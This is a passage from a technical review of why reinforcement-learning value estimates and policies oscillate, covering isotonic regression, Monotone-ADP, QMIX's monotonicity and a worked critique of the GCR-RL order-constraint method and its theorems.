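Huang and colleagues then used the hybrid model to tune a language model through three rounds of self-play. In round t, they multiplied the ranked part by 1 + 1/√t and the circular part by 1 − 1/√t, so the circular part's weight rose from 0 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the preference model built on Gemma-2B, the language model tuned on this schedule scored 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark in which a language model judges answers, compared with 43.0% when both parts had full weight throughout.

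The approach that keeps cycles thus got its best result by mostly suppressing them during training. It is unclear whether the suppression helped, because the schedule also gave the ranked part 1.6 to 2 times its normal weight, which makes each update stronger. The convergence proof covers only the time average of the policies, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the policy oscillated. Three rounds would in any case be too few for the policy to go around most cycles more than about once.

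## How a known order steadies value estimates

Every learner discussed so far has faced an opponent or competed with its own earlier answers. But a learner's value estimates can oscillate even when it acts alone and earns fixed rewards.

The simplest cause is noise, as with the driver who updates the expected time home after every trip. If the step size is a constant α and the trips have a variance of σ², each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old error and adds a fraction α of the new noise. The variance v of the estimate therefore settles where

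v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = ασ²/(2 − α).

If trip times have a standard deviation of six minutes, the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 minutes at α = 0.5 and 1.4 minutes at α = 0.1. Bootstrapping then spreads these fluctuations from state to state.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best option changes with the opponent's policy. In a decision problem with fixed rewards and discounting, however, each state has a single optimal value. Because these values are numbers, they give the states a true order with no loops, and a learner that knows part of this order can use it to correct its estimates.

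### Policies that cycle without an opponent

The policy can still cycle when the value estimates are approximate. A greedy learner estimates the value of each action under its current policy, switches to the action with the highest estimate in each state, and repeats. If the estimates are exact, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, so the learner never returns to a policy it has improved on. Approximate estimates break this guarantee because they can make an action look better than it is.

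Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with two states and one parameter, r. The learner has to estimate the value of state 1 as r and that of state 2 as 2r. In state 1 it can try to stay, which earns a reward, or move to state 2, which earns nothing. From state 2 it always goes back to state 1. Suppose that each attempt to stay earns 1 and succeeds 99% of the time, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Temporal-difference learning then settles on these estimates:

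| Policy in state 1 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Staying looks worth | Moving looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 8.8 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 15.9 |
| move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy alternates forever because an approximation makes state 2 worth twice as much as state 1. Estimates made while staying make moving look better, and vice versa. Staying is the better policy, and the states' true values under it are 9.9 and 8.9.

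If the learner updates r in tiny steps instead, r rises while the learner stays and falls while it moves. The greedy choice switches at r ≈ 1.1, so r settles near that value while the policy keeps flipping, which *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls chattering. Steady values therefore don't prove that the policy has settled.

Others, including Geoffrey Gordon, use "chattering" more loosely for any such oscillation. Gordon described it in a 1996 report on SARSA, an algorithm that moves the estimated value of each action toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next action it actually takes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, he later proved that the parameters of the basic version may oscillate but can't diverge if it uses linear approximation, shrinking steps and a policy that changes only between episodes.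 Each policy pulls the parameters toward its own resting point, and because there are finitely many policies, these points all lie in a bounded region, which keeps the parameters bounded too.

Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, worked out how fast a version of SARSA reaches such a region. They note that existing proofs of convergence to a single point require the policy to change only gradually as the values change. A greedy policy doesn't meet this requirement, because a small change in the values can make it switch actions abruptly.

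Let δ be the largest error in the value estimates and γ the discount factor. Bertsekas shows that the policies can end up worse than optimal by as much as 2γδ/(1 − γ)² if they keep changing, but by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) if they settle. With γ = 0.9, these worst cases are 180δ and 18δ. However, *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that a policy can converge reliably and still be arbitrarily far from optimal, even if the learner could have represented the optimal one.

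The best-known practical case of policy oscillation, in Tetris, is disputed. With a standard set of 22 features, temporal-difference methods averaged a few thousand points, while random search over the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. Bertsekas attributed the gap to oscillation between poor policies. Wagner tested this explanation in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* and found evidence that the main cause was numerical instability instead.

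Wagner also explains oscillation as overshooting. In the smallest example, a learner makes two decisions that it can't tell apart, and earns a reward only for going left and then right. If it goes left with probability q each time, it earns the reward with probability q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2. When it always goes one way, the other way looks better, so a greedy learner jumps back and forth over the peak. A greedy switch is the limit of a policy-gradient step as its size goes to infinity. Small gradient steps climb to the peak and stop, because there is only one objective and the updates don't rotate. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, smaller steps only slow the outward spiral.

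With approximation, different runs can also settle on different policies, possibly even the worst one. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) find this in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, which analyzes learners that usually act greedily but sometimes explore at random. In large neural networks, rapid policy changes may have another source. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) argues that classical policy oscillation is unlikely to explain the changes it studies, because its networks should be able to fit any value function reasonably well.

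### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression adjusts noisy estimates to fit a given order while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose four states have estimates of 1, 3, 2 and 4, and we know their true values increase from first to last. Only the middle pair violates the order, so isotonic regression replaces both estimates with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

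The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, repeats this step until no violations remain. It turns 1, 4, 3, 2 first into 1, 3.5, 3.5, 2 and then, because 2 is still below 3.5, into 1, 3, 3, 3.

If the order is true, this never increases the total squared error. Let y be the raw estimates, p the projected ones and v the true values. Every mixture of two increasing sequences is also increasing, so all points on the line from p to v respect the order. If moving from p toward v brought p closer to y, p would not have been the closest point. The angle at p between y and v is therefore at least 90 degrees, which *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) writes as

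⟨y − p, v − p⟩ ≤ 0.

Expanding the squared distance from y to v then gives

‖y − v‖² ≥ ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − v‖².

So the squared error falls by at least the squared distance the estimates moved. If the true values in the example are 1, 2.9, 3 and 4, the total falls from 1.01 to 0.41. The guarantee covers only the total, so individual estimates can get worse, as the second does here when it moves from 3 to 2.5. Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, proved that the largest single error can't increase either.

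The gain comes mostly from averaging. The mean of m independent estimates has 1/m of the variance of one, but isotonic regression pools only estimates that happen to be out of order. Take two states with equal true values and normal noise of variance σ². Half the time their estimates are out of order, and isotonic regression replaces both with their average. This reduces the variance of each estimate by 33% and its mean squared error by 25%. The error falls less because the lower-ranked state's estimate becomes slightly too low on average and the higher-ranked state's slightly too high.

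If the true values differ by much more than the noise, the estimates rarely violate the order, so the constraint has almost no effect. A known order therefore helps most early in learning, or when many states have similar values.

A known order helps more when the chain of states is longer. When each of n states has one noisy observation and the true values increase within a fixed range, the typical error after isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so it halves when there are eight times as many states. Without the constraint, each state's typical error stays at σ however many states there are.

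The gain is larger if the true values form k flat steps. The mean squared error is then at most (kσ²/n) × 4 log(en/k), according to *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017). For 1,000 states and five steps, this bound is about 13% of the error without the constraint, and it holds even if the locations of the steps are unknown.

Orders with several dimensions help less, because two states can't be ranked if each is better than the other in some respect. Two states drawn at random are comparable half the time with two dimensions and one time in eight with four. *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs* (2018) gives an estimation error rate of (K/n)^(2/d) for K flat pieces in d dimensions. For a single flat piece and 10,000 states, the rate is 0.0001 with two dimensions and 0.01 with four.

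All of these rates assume independent noise. Bootstrapped estimates share errors, so averaging them removes less of the error. If the driver's estimate from the highway exit is ten minutes too high and the estimate from the office has the same error because it was bootstrapped from the first, their average is still ten minutes too high.

### When the order is wrong

A false order adds an error that more data can't remove. If two states have true values of 3 and 2 but the constraint requires the first to be no higher than the second, both estimates will approach 2.5 as data grows. Yang and Barber proved that the largest such bias is at most the largest amount by which the true values violate the order. It is also at least half that amount, and in this example it is exactly half. The bias nearly reaches the upper limit when a single high-valued state comes before a long row of low ones, because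 the average then lies close to the low values.

A slightly wrong order can help at first. Suppose trip times from each of two parking lots have a standard deviation of six minutes, and the average times differ by one minute, but the constraint reverses their order. Isotonic regression lowers the expected squared error while the driver has averaged fewer than about 50 trips from each lot. After that, it raises the error. A test that stops early could therefore make a false order look beneficial.

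An order constraint can also affect policy cycles. Bertsekas proved that, without noise, greedy policy iteration stops after finitely many rounds if the step that turns raw values into stored estimates meets two conditions. Raising a raw value must never lower a stored estimate, and repeatedly evaluating a policy must converge to a single answer. Isotonic regression with fixed weights meets both. It meets the second because, as Yang and Barber showed, it never increases the largest difference between two sets of values, and discounting shrinks that difference at every evaluation. So a learner that stores one value per state and applies isotonic regression doesn't cycle, even if the assumed order is false.

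This argument doesn't apply when an order is added on top of some other approximation. In the two-state example, adding the true order stops the cycle. State 2 is worth less than state 1, and the estimates r and 2r can satisfy that order only if r is zero or negative. The best fit is then r = 0 under either policy. The learner settles on staying, which is optimal, but it estimates a value of 0 for a state worth 9.9.

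### Monotone-ADP

Jiang and Powell (2014), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions*, tested an order constraint inside a reinforcement learner. Many practical problems have a suitable order. A full battery is worth at least as much as a half-full one if storing energy is free, and a machine in good condition is worth at least as much as a worn one. Their algorithm, Monotone-ADP, stores a separate value for each state and point in time. After visiting a state, it does the following:

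1. Move the state's estimate part of the way toward the newly observed value, and call the result z.
2. Raise the estimate of every higher-ranked state that is below z to z.
3. Lower the estimate of every lower-ranked state that is above z to z.

Monotone-ADP differs from isotonic regression in that the visited state always keeps its new value. Jiang and Powell explain that isotonic regression would learn very little at the start. If 100 states in a row all have estimates of 0 and the 50th gets a new value of 10, isotonic regression spreads the 10 over that state and the 50 above it, leaving each at about 0.2, while Monotone-ADP sets all 51 to 10.

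The same rule spreads noise. Suppose four states have correct estimates of 2, 4, 5 and 7, and one unlucky observation changes the second to 6:

| Method | Estimates afterward | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2, 6, 5, 7 | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 2, 5.5, 5.5, 7 | 2.5 |
| Monotone-ADP | 2, 6, 6, 7 | 5 |

Monotone-ADP can thus increase the total error even when the order is true. It still converges to the optimal values if the order is true, the learner keeps visiting every state, the noise averages to zero, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Asynchronous value iteration, the same algorithm without steps 2 and 3, also converges in theory, but the constraint changes how fast the learner converges.

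Jiang and Powell tried the algorithm on three kinds of problem that they could also solve exactly. They measured the quality of the resulting policies over 1,000 simulated runs, and compared computing times:

| Problem | Number of states | Time to a near-optimal policy, as a share of the exact method's time |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worn asset (five versions) | 1,331 to 19.5 million | 4.3% to 13.1% |
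| Storing energy (two versions) | 71,176 and 117,096 | 1.9% and 0.7% |
| Treating diabetes (two versions) | 1.3 million | 1.5% and 1.2% |

Asynchronous value iteration is Monotone-ADP without the monotone constraint, so comparing the two isolates the constraint's effect. On the replacement problems, asynchronous value iteration barely made progress even with 1,331 states. On the diabetes problem with free treatment, it came within about 15% of Monotone-ADP. When each treatment cost 2 units, it never got above 10% of the optimal score. It changed one state's value at a time, so the estimated benefit of treatment grew too slowly to outweigh even this small cost.

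That is strong evidence that a true order speeds up learning, but weak evidence that it reduces swings. The unconstrained learner failed because its values hardly moved, and Jiang and Powell didn't report how much the estimates varied. They did see what they believed to be policy oscillation in another competing method, which approximated values with polynomials and alternated between good and poor policies. Monotone-ADP imposes the order and also doesn't use polynomials, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

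### What "monotonic" means in QMIX

*QMIX* (2018) introduced a widely used method for teams of agents that share one reward. Each agent has a value for each of its actions, and a "mixing" network combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value. The network is monotonic, meaning the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. QMIX guarantees this by giving the mixing network only nonnegative weights, though they can depend on the state in any way.

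The monotonicity constraint is meant to let agents choose actions separately. The learner has access to all the information during training, but afterward each agent has to act on its own observations. If every agent picks the action with the highest value by its own estimate, monotonicity ensures that the combination also has the highest estimated team value. The constraint was not designed to damp oscillation, and it doesn't require an order known in advance, because the agents learn their own rankings.

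The price is that some payoff tables don't fit. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a monotonic payoff as one in which each agent's actions have a ranking that holds whatever the other agents do. Suppose two robots can lift a crate together, but drop it if only one of them lifts:

| | B lifts | B waits | B recharges |
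|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| A waits | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A recharges | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting is A's best action if B lifts and its worst otherwise, so no single ranking of A's actions holds for everything B might do. If the robots try all nine combinations equally often, the monotonic table with the smallest squared error has −8.4 wherever either robot lifts and 0 everywhere else. This is isotonic regression with a false order. It averages the 6 for lifting together with the four −12s for lifting alone, so the robots settle on doing nothing and never earn the 6.

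In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested QMIX without the monotonicity constraint. With mostly greedy exploration, it reliably found the best combination of actions in small payoff tables like this one, and it beat monotonic methods on harder benchmarks. They attribute this to feedback between the values and the agents' choices. In their analysis, solutions that fit the payoffs perfectly but lead the agents to the wrong actions are unstable saddle points, so learning moves away from them.

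That part of the proof can't be right as stated. The loss in the analysis is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative. A perfect fit has a loss of zero, so it is a minimum, and gradient descent has no downhill direction from there. The experimental results may still hold for another reason, such as the path learning takes before it reaches a perfect fit. The experiments suggest that teams can learn well without QMIX's constraint, but they compare the agents' results, and a better final result doesn't show whether the values swung less during learning.

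### Evidence on variance itself

*Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (February 2026) addresses variance more directly. It adds two constraints to a learner's values, a partial order of states and a requirement that symmetric states have matching values. Its theory divides the error into variance and bias, as in isotonic regression. Both constraints reduce variance but add a bias that grows with the mismatch between the assumed and real structure. If the assumed structure is approximately right, the reduction in variance outweighs the bias.

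The work also reports smoother learning curves when the learner uses both constraints, and attributes part of the effect to the order constraint suppressing oscillation. This is suggestive, but a learning curve tracks only performance, and combining the constraints doesn't show how much of the smoothing came from the order. The work's bounds concern the Bellman residual, the gap between a state's estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and they assume approximately independent samples. A more direct test would record each state's estimate throughout training, with and without the order constraint, and compare its variance and its distance from the true value.

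## A method that learns an acyclic order while it learns values

Isotonic regression and Monotone-ADP need someone to supply the order. Often nobody knows it, so the learner has to infer it from the same experience it uses to estimate values. Zhang, Fang and Lan introduced a method that does this, GCR-RL, in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*. GCR-RL makes the order acyclic by removing loops, then applies a monotone constraint so that the values follow it.

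The researchers argue that loops let values bounce among a few states, and that removing the loops stops this. According to the lay summary of the ICML 2026 conference version, *Geometric Coherence Learning for Structuring Value Functions in Plain MDPs*, the method "prevents the learning process from cycling between conflicting estimates".

### Building the order

GCR-RL is an addition to an ordinary deep Q-learner, a network that estimates the value of each action in each state. A state's value, V(s), is the value of its best action. For each small batch of recorded steps, the program does the following:

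1. It computes a nudge Δ for each step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus V(s). A positive nudge means that the estimate for s looks too low.
2. It gives the step a score of σ(Δ/τ) × c. The logistic function σ converts the nudge to a number between 0 and 1, τ sets how sharply it does so, and c lowers the score if the next state's actions differ a lot in value.
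3. It proposes arrows between states that the network represents similarly, and keeps those with the highest scores. An arrow from u to v means that u should be worth at least δ more than v, where δ is zero or a positive margin.
4. It adds the arrows from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop.
5. It pulls the values toward the resulting order.

c measures how much the choice of next action matters, although it is meant to measure confidence. If the next state has two actions worth 1 and 3, c cuts the score by 63%, even if the learner knows both values precisely.

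Step 4 is similar to the greedy removal of cycles from preference data. Every arrow it skips would close a loop if added, but it doesn't always keep the best set of arrows. Suppose a mistaken arrow from Y to X scores 0.9, and four correct arrows, X to P, P to Y, X to Q and Q to Y, score 0.8 each. The program adds the mistaken arrow first and then has to skip two of the correct ones.

Step 5 has a soft version and a hard one. The soft version adjusts the values to minimize the average squared change plus μ times the average squared violation of the order, then trains the network toward the adjusted values. With two states and one violated arrow, the best adjustment removes 80% of the violation at μ = 1 and 98% at μ = 10. As μ grows, the result approaches isotonic regression. In practice, the program takes only one to five gradient steps on this minimization in each batch.

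The hard version removes any part of the learning step that would change the gap in value between two linked states, then corrects the remaining violations. Applying this to every arrow would be too strict, because if the arrows linked all the states in a batch, the states' values could only rise or fall together. The researchers therefore suggest including only arrows that the values violate or nearly violate. Their experiments use the soft version.

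Either way, the order is acyclic only within a batch. In theory, each new order keeps the earlier comparisons and adds more, but the training procedure builds a new order from every batch. One batch can therefore put A over B, the next B over C, and the next C over A. If a hard projection enforces these in turn with a margin of 1, and nothing else changes the values, three states that start at 0 end up repeating this pattern forever:

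| Order in the batch | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| C over A | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Here the constraint itself causes the oscillation, although no single batch contains a loop.

### Which way an arrow points

It isn't clear how GCR-RL sets an arrow's direction. The score belongs to a single recorded step, but an arrow needs two states. In one of the proofs, a positive nudge produces an arrow from u_i to v_i, but neither state is defined. The notation is also inconsistent, because the introduction penalizes a state for being worth more than the state its arrow leads to, while the later constraint requires it to be worth more.

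The most natural guess is that u_i is the state the learner just left and v_i is a similar state, so the method ranks a state above its neighbor when its estimate should rise. This order can be wrong because a nudge measures how far an estimate has to move, not how high the value is. Suppose one state has an estimate of 3 and a true value of 4, and its neighbor has a correct estimate of 6. The first state gets a nudge of +1, so the method ranks it above the second. Isotonic regression with this false order sets both estimates to 4.5, which raises the total squared error from 1 to 2.5.

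The nudges also become less informative as learning succeeds. Once the estimates are right, the nudge for the best action averages zero, so its sign is noise. Yet the researchers recommend increasing the weight of the order constraint as the estimates settle. Their proof that the learned order converges to part of the true one assumes that the average nudge in each state stays at least a fixed distance from zero. For a learner that mostly chooses the best action, this assumption fails once the values have converged.

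### A chain with a rock-paper-scissors loop

The most relevant experiment uses a task called the Noisy-RPS Chain. Ten states form a chain ordered by distance from a goal, and rewards encourage moving toward it. Three more states form a loop with rock-paper-scissors rewards. Moves from certain states in the chain sometimes detour through the loop before returning to the chain.

The loop is only in the rewards, because optimal values can't form a cycle. The task therefore tests whether the method can handle misleading comparisons, not whether it can stabilize a learner whose preferences are actually cyclic.

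GCR-RL also has a symmetry module, which learns that some situations are equivalent, such as a maze and its mirror image with left and right swapped, and makes their values match. The researchers tested each part alone and compared the method with Rainbow, an improved deep Q-learner. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Method | Area under the learning curve | Steps to threshold | Final return |
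|---|---|---|---|
| Full GCR-RL | 0.990 ± 0.01 | 36 ± 7 | 21.6 ± 0.2 |
| Order constraint alone | 0.831 ± 0.03 | 63 ± 20 | 20.9 ± 0.0 |
| Symmetry alone | 0.717 ± 0.00 | 77 ± 12 | 20.7 ± 0.0 |
| Rainbow | 0.000 ± 0.00 | 9 ± 0 | 20.7 ± 0.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the full method and symmetry alone, which differ only in the order constraint. Adding the constraint cut the steps needed to reach the threshold by more than half. It also raised the average final return on all nine tasks in the preprint, including five Atari games, although the confidence intervals overlap on four of them. This is reasonable evidence that the constraint helps a learner that already has the symmetry module.

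The effect of the constraint on its own is harder to determine, because the results table has no column for plain Double-DQN, the standard Q-learner on which GCR-RL is built. The parts also interact in ways that are hard to interpret. A variant of GCR-RL that couldn't relabel actions had an area of 0.746, less than with the order constraint alone.

The Rainbow row can't come from a normal learning curve, so it isn't evidence of how fast Rainbow learned. The row lists an area of zero, but a learner that reaches the threshold first and finishes with a return of 20.7 should have a large area under its curve. Rainbow also has an area of zero and a threshold time of exactly 9 in a gridworld task where its final return was the worst. A log with only one evaluation would explain both cases, because a curve with one point has no area, and the paper's definition assigns the last step of the measurement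 period to a run that never reaches the threshold.

The full method's final return is only about 4% higher than Rainbow's, so the loop apparently does little lasting damage to a learner without an order constraint.

None of the metrics measures oscillation. Besides those in the table, they include the standard deviation of final returns across runs and the worst run's return. The researchers list lower Bellman residuals and more stable value learning among their findings, but their metrics include neither. A method can improve on every metric by learning faster, even if its values swing as much as before. Only the theorems and the smoother learning curves therefore support the claim of damping.

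### What the theorems assume

The preprint has three main theorems about the effect of the order constraint.

Theorem 3.6 bounds the Bellman residual after one training step by its old value, minus a constant times the violations of the order, plus another constant times the squared distance between the adjusted values and the network's values. The proof assumes that correcting a violated arrow reduces the Bellman residual, apart from a quadratic error term. That assumption is most of what the theorem is supposed to show, and it can fail if an arrow points the wrong way.

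The researchers also say that the residual falls overall if μ is large enough, but their bound doesn't imply this. The subtracted term depends on the violations left after the adjustment. A large μ removes nearly all of them, so that term goes to zero, but the squared distance does not. With two states and an initial violation of d, the squared distance approaches d²/2.

The proof of Theorem 3.7, on stability, models learning near a resting point, where each step multiplies the errors by a matrix and adds fresh noise. If the matrix shrinks every error to at most α times its size, with α < 1, the variance of the errors is at most 1/(1 − α²) times that of the noise. The order constraint is supposed to reduce α. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, would lower the limit from 5.3 to 2.8 times the noise variance.

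But the proof assumes that α is below 1 even without the constraint. Such a learner already settles, apart from noise, so the theorem can't show that the constraint stops a persistent cycle. The proof also treats learning as gradient descent on a fixed loss. The matrix is then symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the errors don't rotate. Temporal-difference learning generally isn't gradient descent on a fixed loss, because its targets depend on its own estimates.

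The theorem's more detailed version claims that the limit keeps falling as the order penalty gets heavier. This is false even under the proof's assumptions. Take a single estimate with a step size of 0.1, where the ordinary loss has a curvature of 1 and the penalty adds λ. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1(1 + λ):

| λ | Factor per step | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | shrinks steadily |
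| 9 | 0 | disappears at once |
| 14 | −0.5 | shrinks while changing sign |
| 19 | −1 | swings forever |
| 29 | −2 | swings wider each time |

A penalty that is too heavy for the step size therefore creates the oscillation that it is meant to prevent.

**Bias and variance (Theorem 3.8).** The theorem splits the squared error into variance and squared bias, which is possible for any estimator. To show that the constraint reduces variance, the proof uses the fact that projecting onto a fixed order never increases variance, but GCR-RL's order isn't fixed, because it comes from the same noisy data as the values.

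Suppose two estimates are steady at 1 and 0, and noise ranks the first state higher in half the batches and the second higher in the other half. Projection doesn't change the estimates in the first case, but sets both to 0.5 in the second. This raises the variance of each value from 0 to 1/16. The theorem also concerns variance across repeated training runs, so even with a fixed order, it would show that values differ less between runs, but not that they swing less within a run.

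### The spectral radius argument

The appendix addresses oscillation more directly. Let J be the matrix that turns the errors at one step into the errors at the next, and let P be the projection that keeps the values on the active constraints. With the constraints, PJ replaces J. The spectral radius ρ of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and here it determines how fast errors shrink or grow in the long run. The appendix claims that ρ(PJ) ≤ ρ(J).

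The argument uses the norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in one step. A projection can't stretch any vector, so ‖PJ‖ ≤ ‖J‖. A spectral radius never exceeds the norm, so ρ(PJ) ≤ ‖J‖. Both bounds are correct, but ρ(J) is also at most ‖J‖, so they don't show whether ρ(PJ) is smaller or larger than ρ(J).

A two-state chain shows what can go wrong. State 1 leads to state 2 without a reward, and leaving state 2 earns 10 and ends the task. Without discounting, both states are worth 10. Each sweep sets the estimate for state 1 to the old estimate for state 2, and the estimate for state 2 to 10, so J has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and a spectral radius of 0.

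Now add the true constraint that state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1. When the estimates violate it, isotonic regression replaces both with their average, so every entry of P is 1/2. PJ has rows (0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2), and its spectral radius is 1/2. If both estimates start at 18, they develop as follows:

| Sweep | States 1 and 2, no constraint | States 1 and 2, true order imposed |
|---|---|---|
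| 0 | 18, 18 | 18, 18 |
| 1 | 18, 10 | 14, 14 |
| 2 | 10, 10 | 12, 12 |
| 3 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 |

Each projection reduces the total squared error, as isotonic regression always does when the order is true. But it does this partly by making state 2's correct estimate wrong, and the next sweep copies that error to state 1. So a constraint that improves a single set of noisy estimates can slow learning that bootstraps.

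The largest error never grows in this example, but it can grow when the learner approximates the values. If J had a 3 in place of the 1, the unconstrained errors would still reach zero after two steps, while the projected errors would eventually grow by 50% at every step.

The inequality does hold when J is a normal matrix, meaning that JJᵀ = JᵀJ, because the spectral radius then equals the norm. Symmetric matrices are normal, but they produce no rotation to damp. Rotations are also normal, so the inequality covers the two-number game in which one player lowers xy and the other raises it. With a step size of 0.1, a plain gradient step moves the players from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). If a constraint requires x = y, the projection returns them to (1, 1) after every step. The spectral radius falls from 1.005 to 1 and the circling stops, but the players never get closer to the equilibrium at (0,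 0).

### An experiment that could settle it

The chain is small enough for researchers to calculate every state's true value, which makes it a good place to measure oscillation directly. They could train Double-DQN on it in five forms:

- with no order constraint
- with GCR-RL's order constraint but no symmetry module
- with the same constraint, but without removing loops
- with the true order
- with a random acyclic order, redrawn for every batch

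The random order would show how much of any damping comes from pulling values together, whatever the order. The version that keeps its loops would test whether acyclicity itself matters. It might well be the steadiest version, because with no margin, all the values in a loop of arrows must be equal, and removing an arrow to break the loop lets them differ.

The comparison also has to account for learning speed, because smaller steps reduce variance even when a learner has no acyclic order, as with the driver's travel-time estimates. Researchers should therefore tune each learner's step size until all five learn equally fast before comparing their variance.

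For every run, they would record each state's estimate after each update, discard the early part of training, and calculate the variance over time. They would also count how often the best action changes and measure how far each average estimate is from the true value, since a constraint can stabilize an estimate at the wrong value. They would report the spread between runs separately. Repeating everything with different detour probabilities, including zero, would show how much of the oscillation comes from the loop.

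It would also help to measure how circular the comparisons are. Counting the arrows that GCR-RL skips because they would close a loop is simpler and more relevant than using the residual from *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*. In that paper, Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) split temporal-difference errors into a part that one number per state can explain and a residual, which they interpret as path dependence around cycles. The residual can miss a loop completely when the learner discounts future rewards. Their method gives each state s a number u(s), and these numbers explain an error of u(s′) − γu(s) on a move from s to s′. If three states form a loop, every move has an error of 1, and γ is 0.9, then setting u to 10 for every state explains all the errors, because 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

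The results would support the claim that the constraint damps oscillation if the learned order reduced variance over time more than the random order did, at equal learning speed and without moving the estimates away from the true values. If only the true order did this, the constraint would be sound, but temporal-difference signals would be a poor way to find the order.

The chain has no cycle in its values, so a second test should use rock-paper-scissors in self-play, where the learner estimates the value of each option against its current opponent. The test should measure the policy's variance and its distance from the equal mix, because a constraint can stop the movement in the wrong place, as in the two-number game. GCR-RL might also fail to stop the movement. The most valuable option changes with the opponent's policy, and the program rebuilds its order from every batch, so the order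 could cycle along with the policy.
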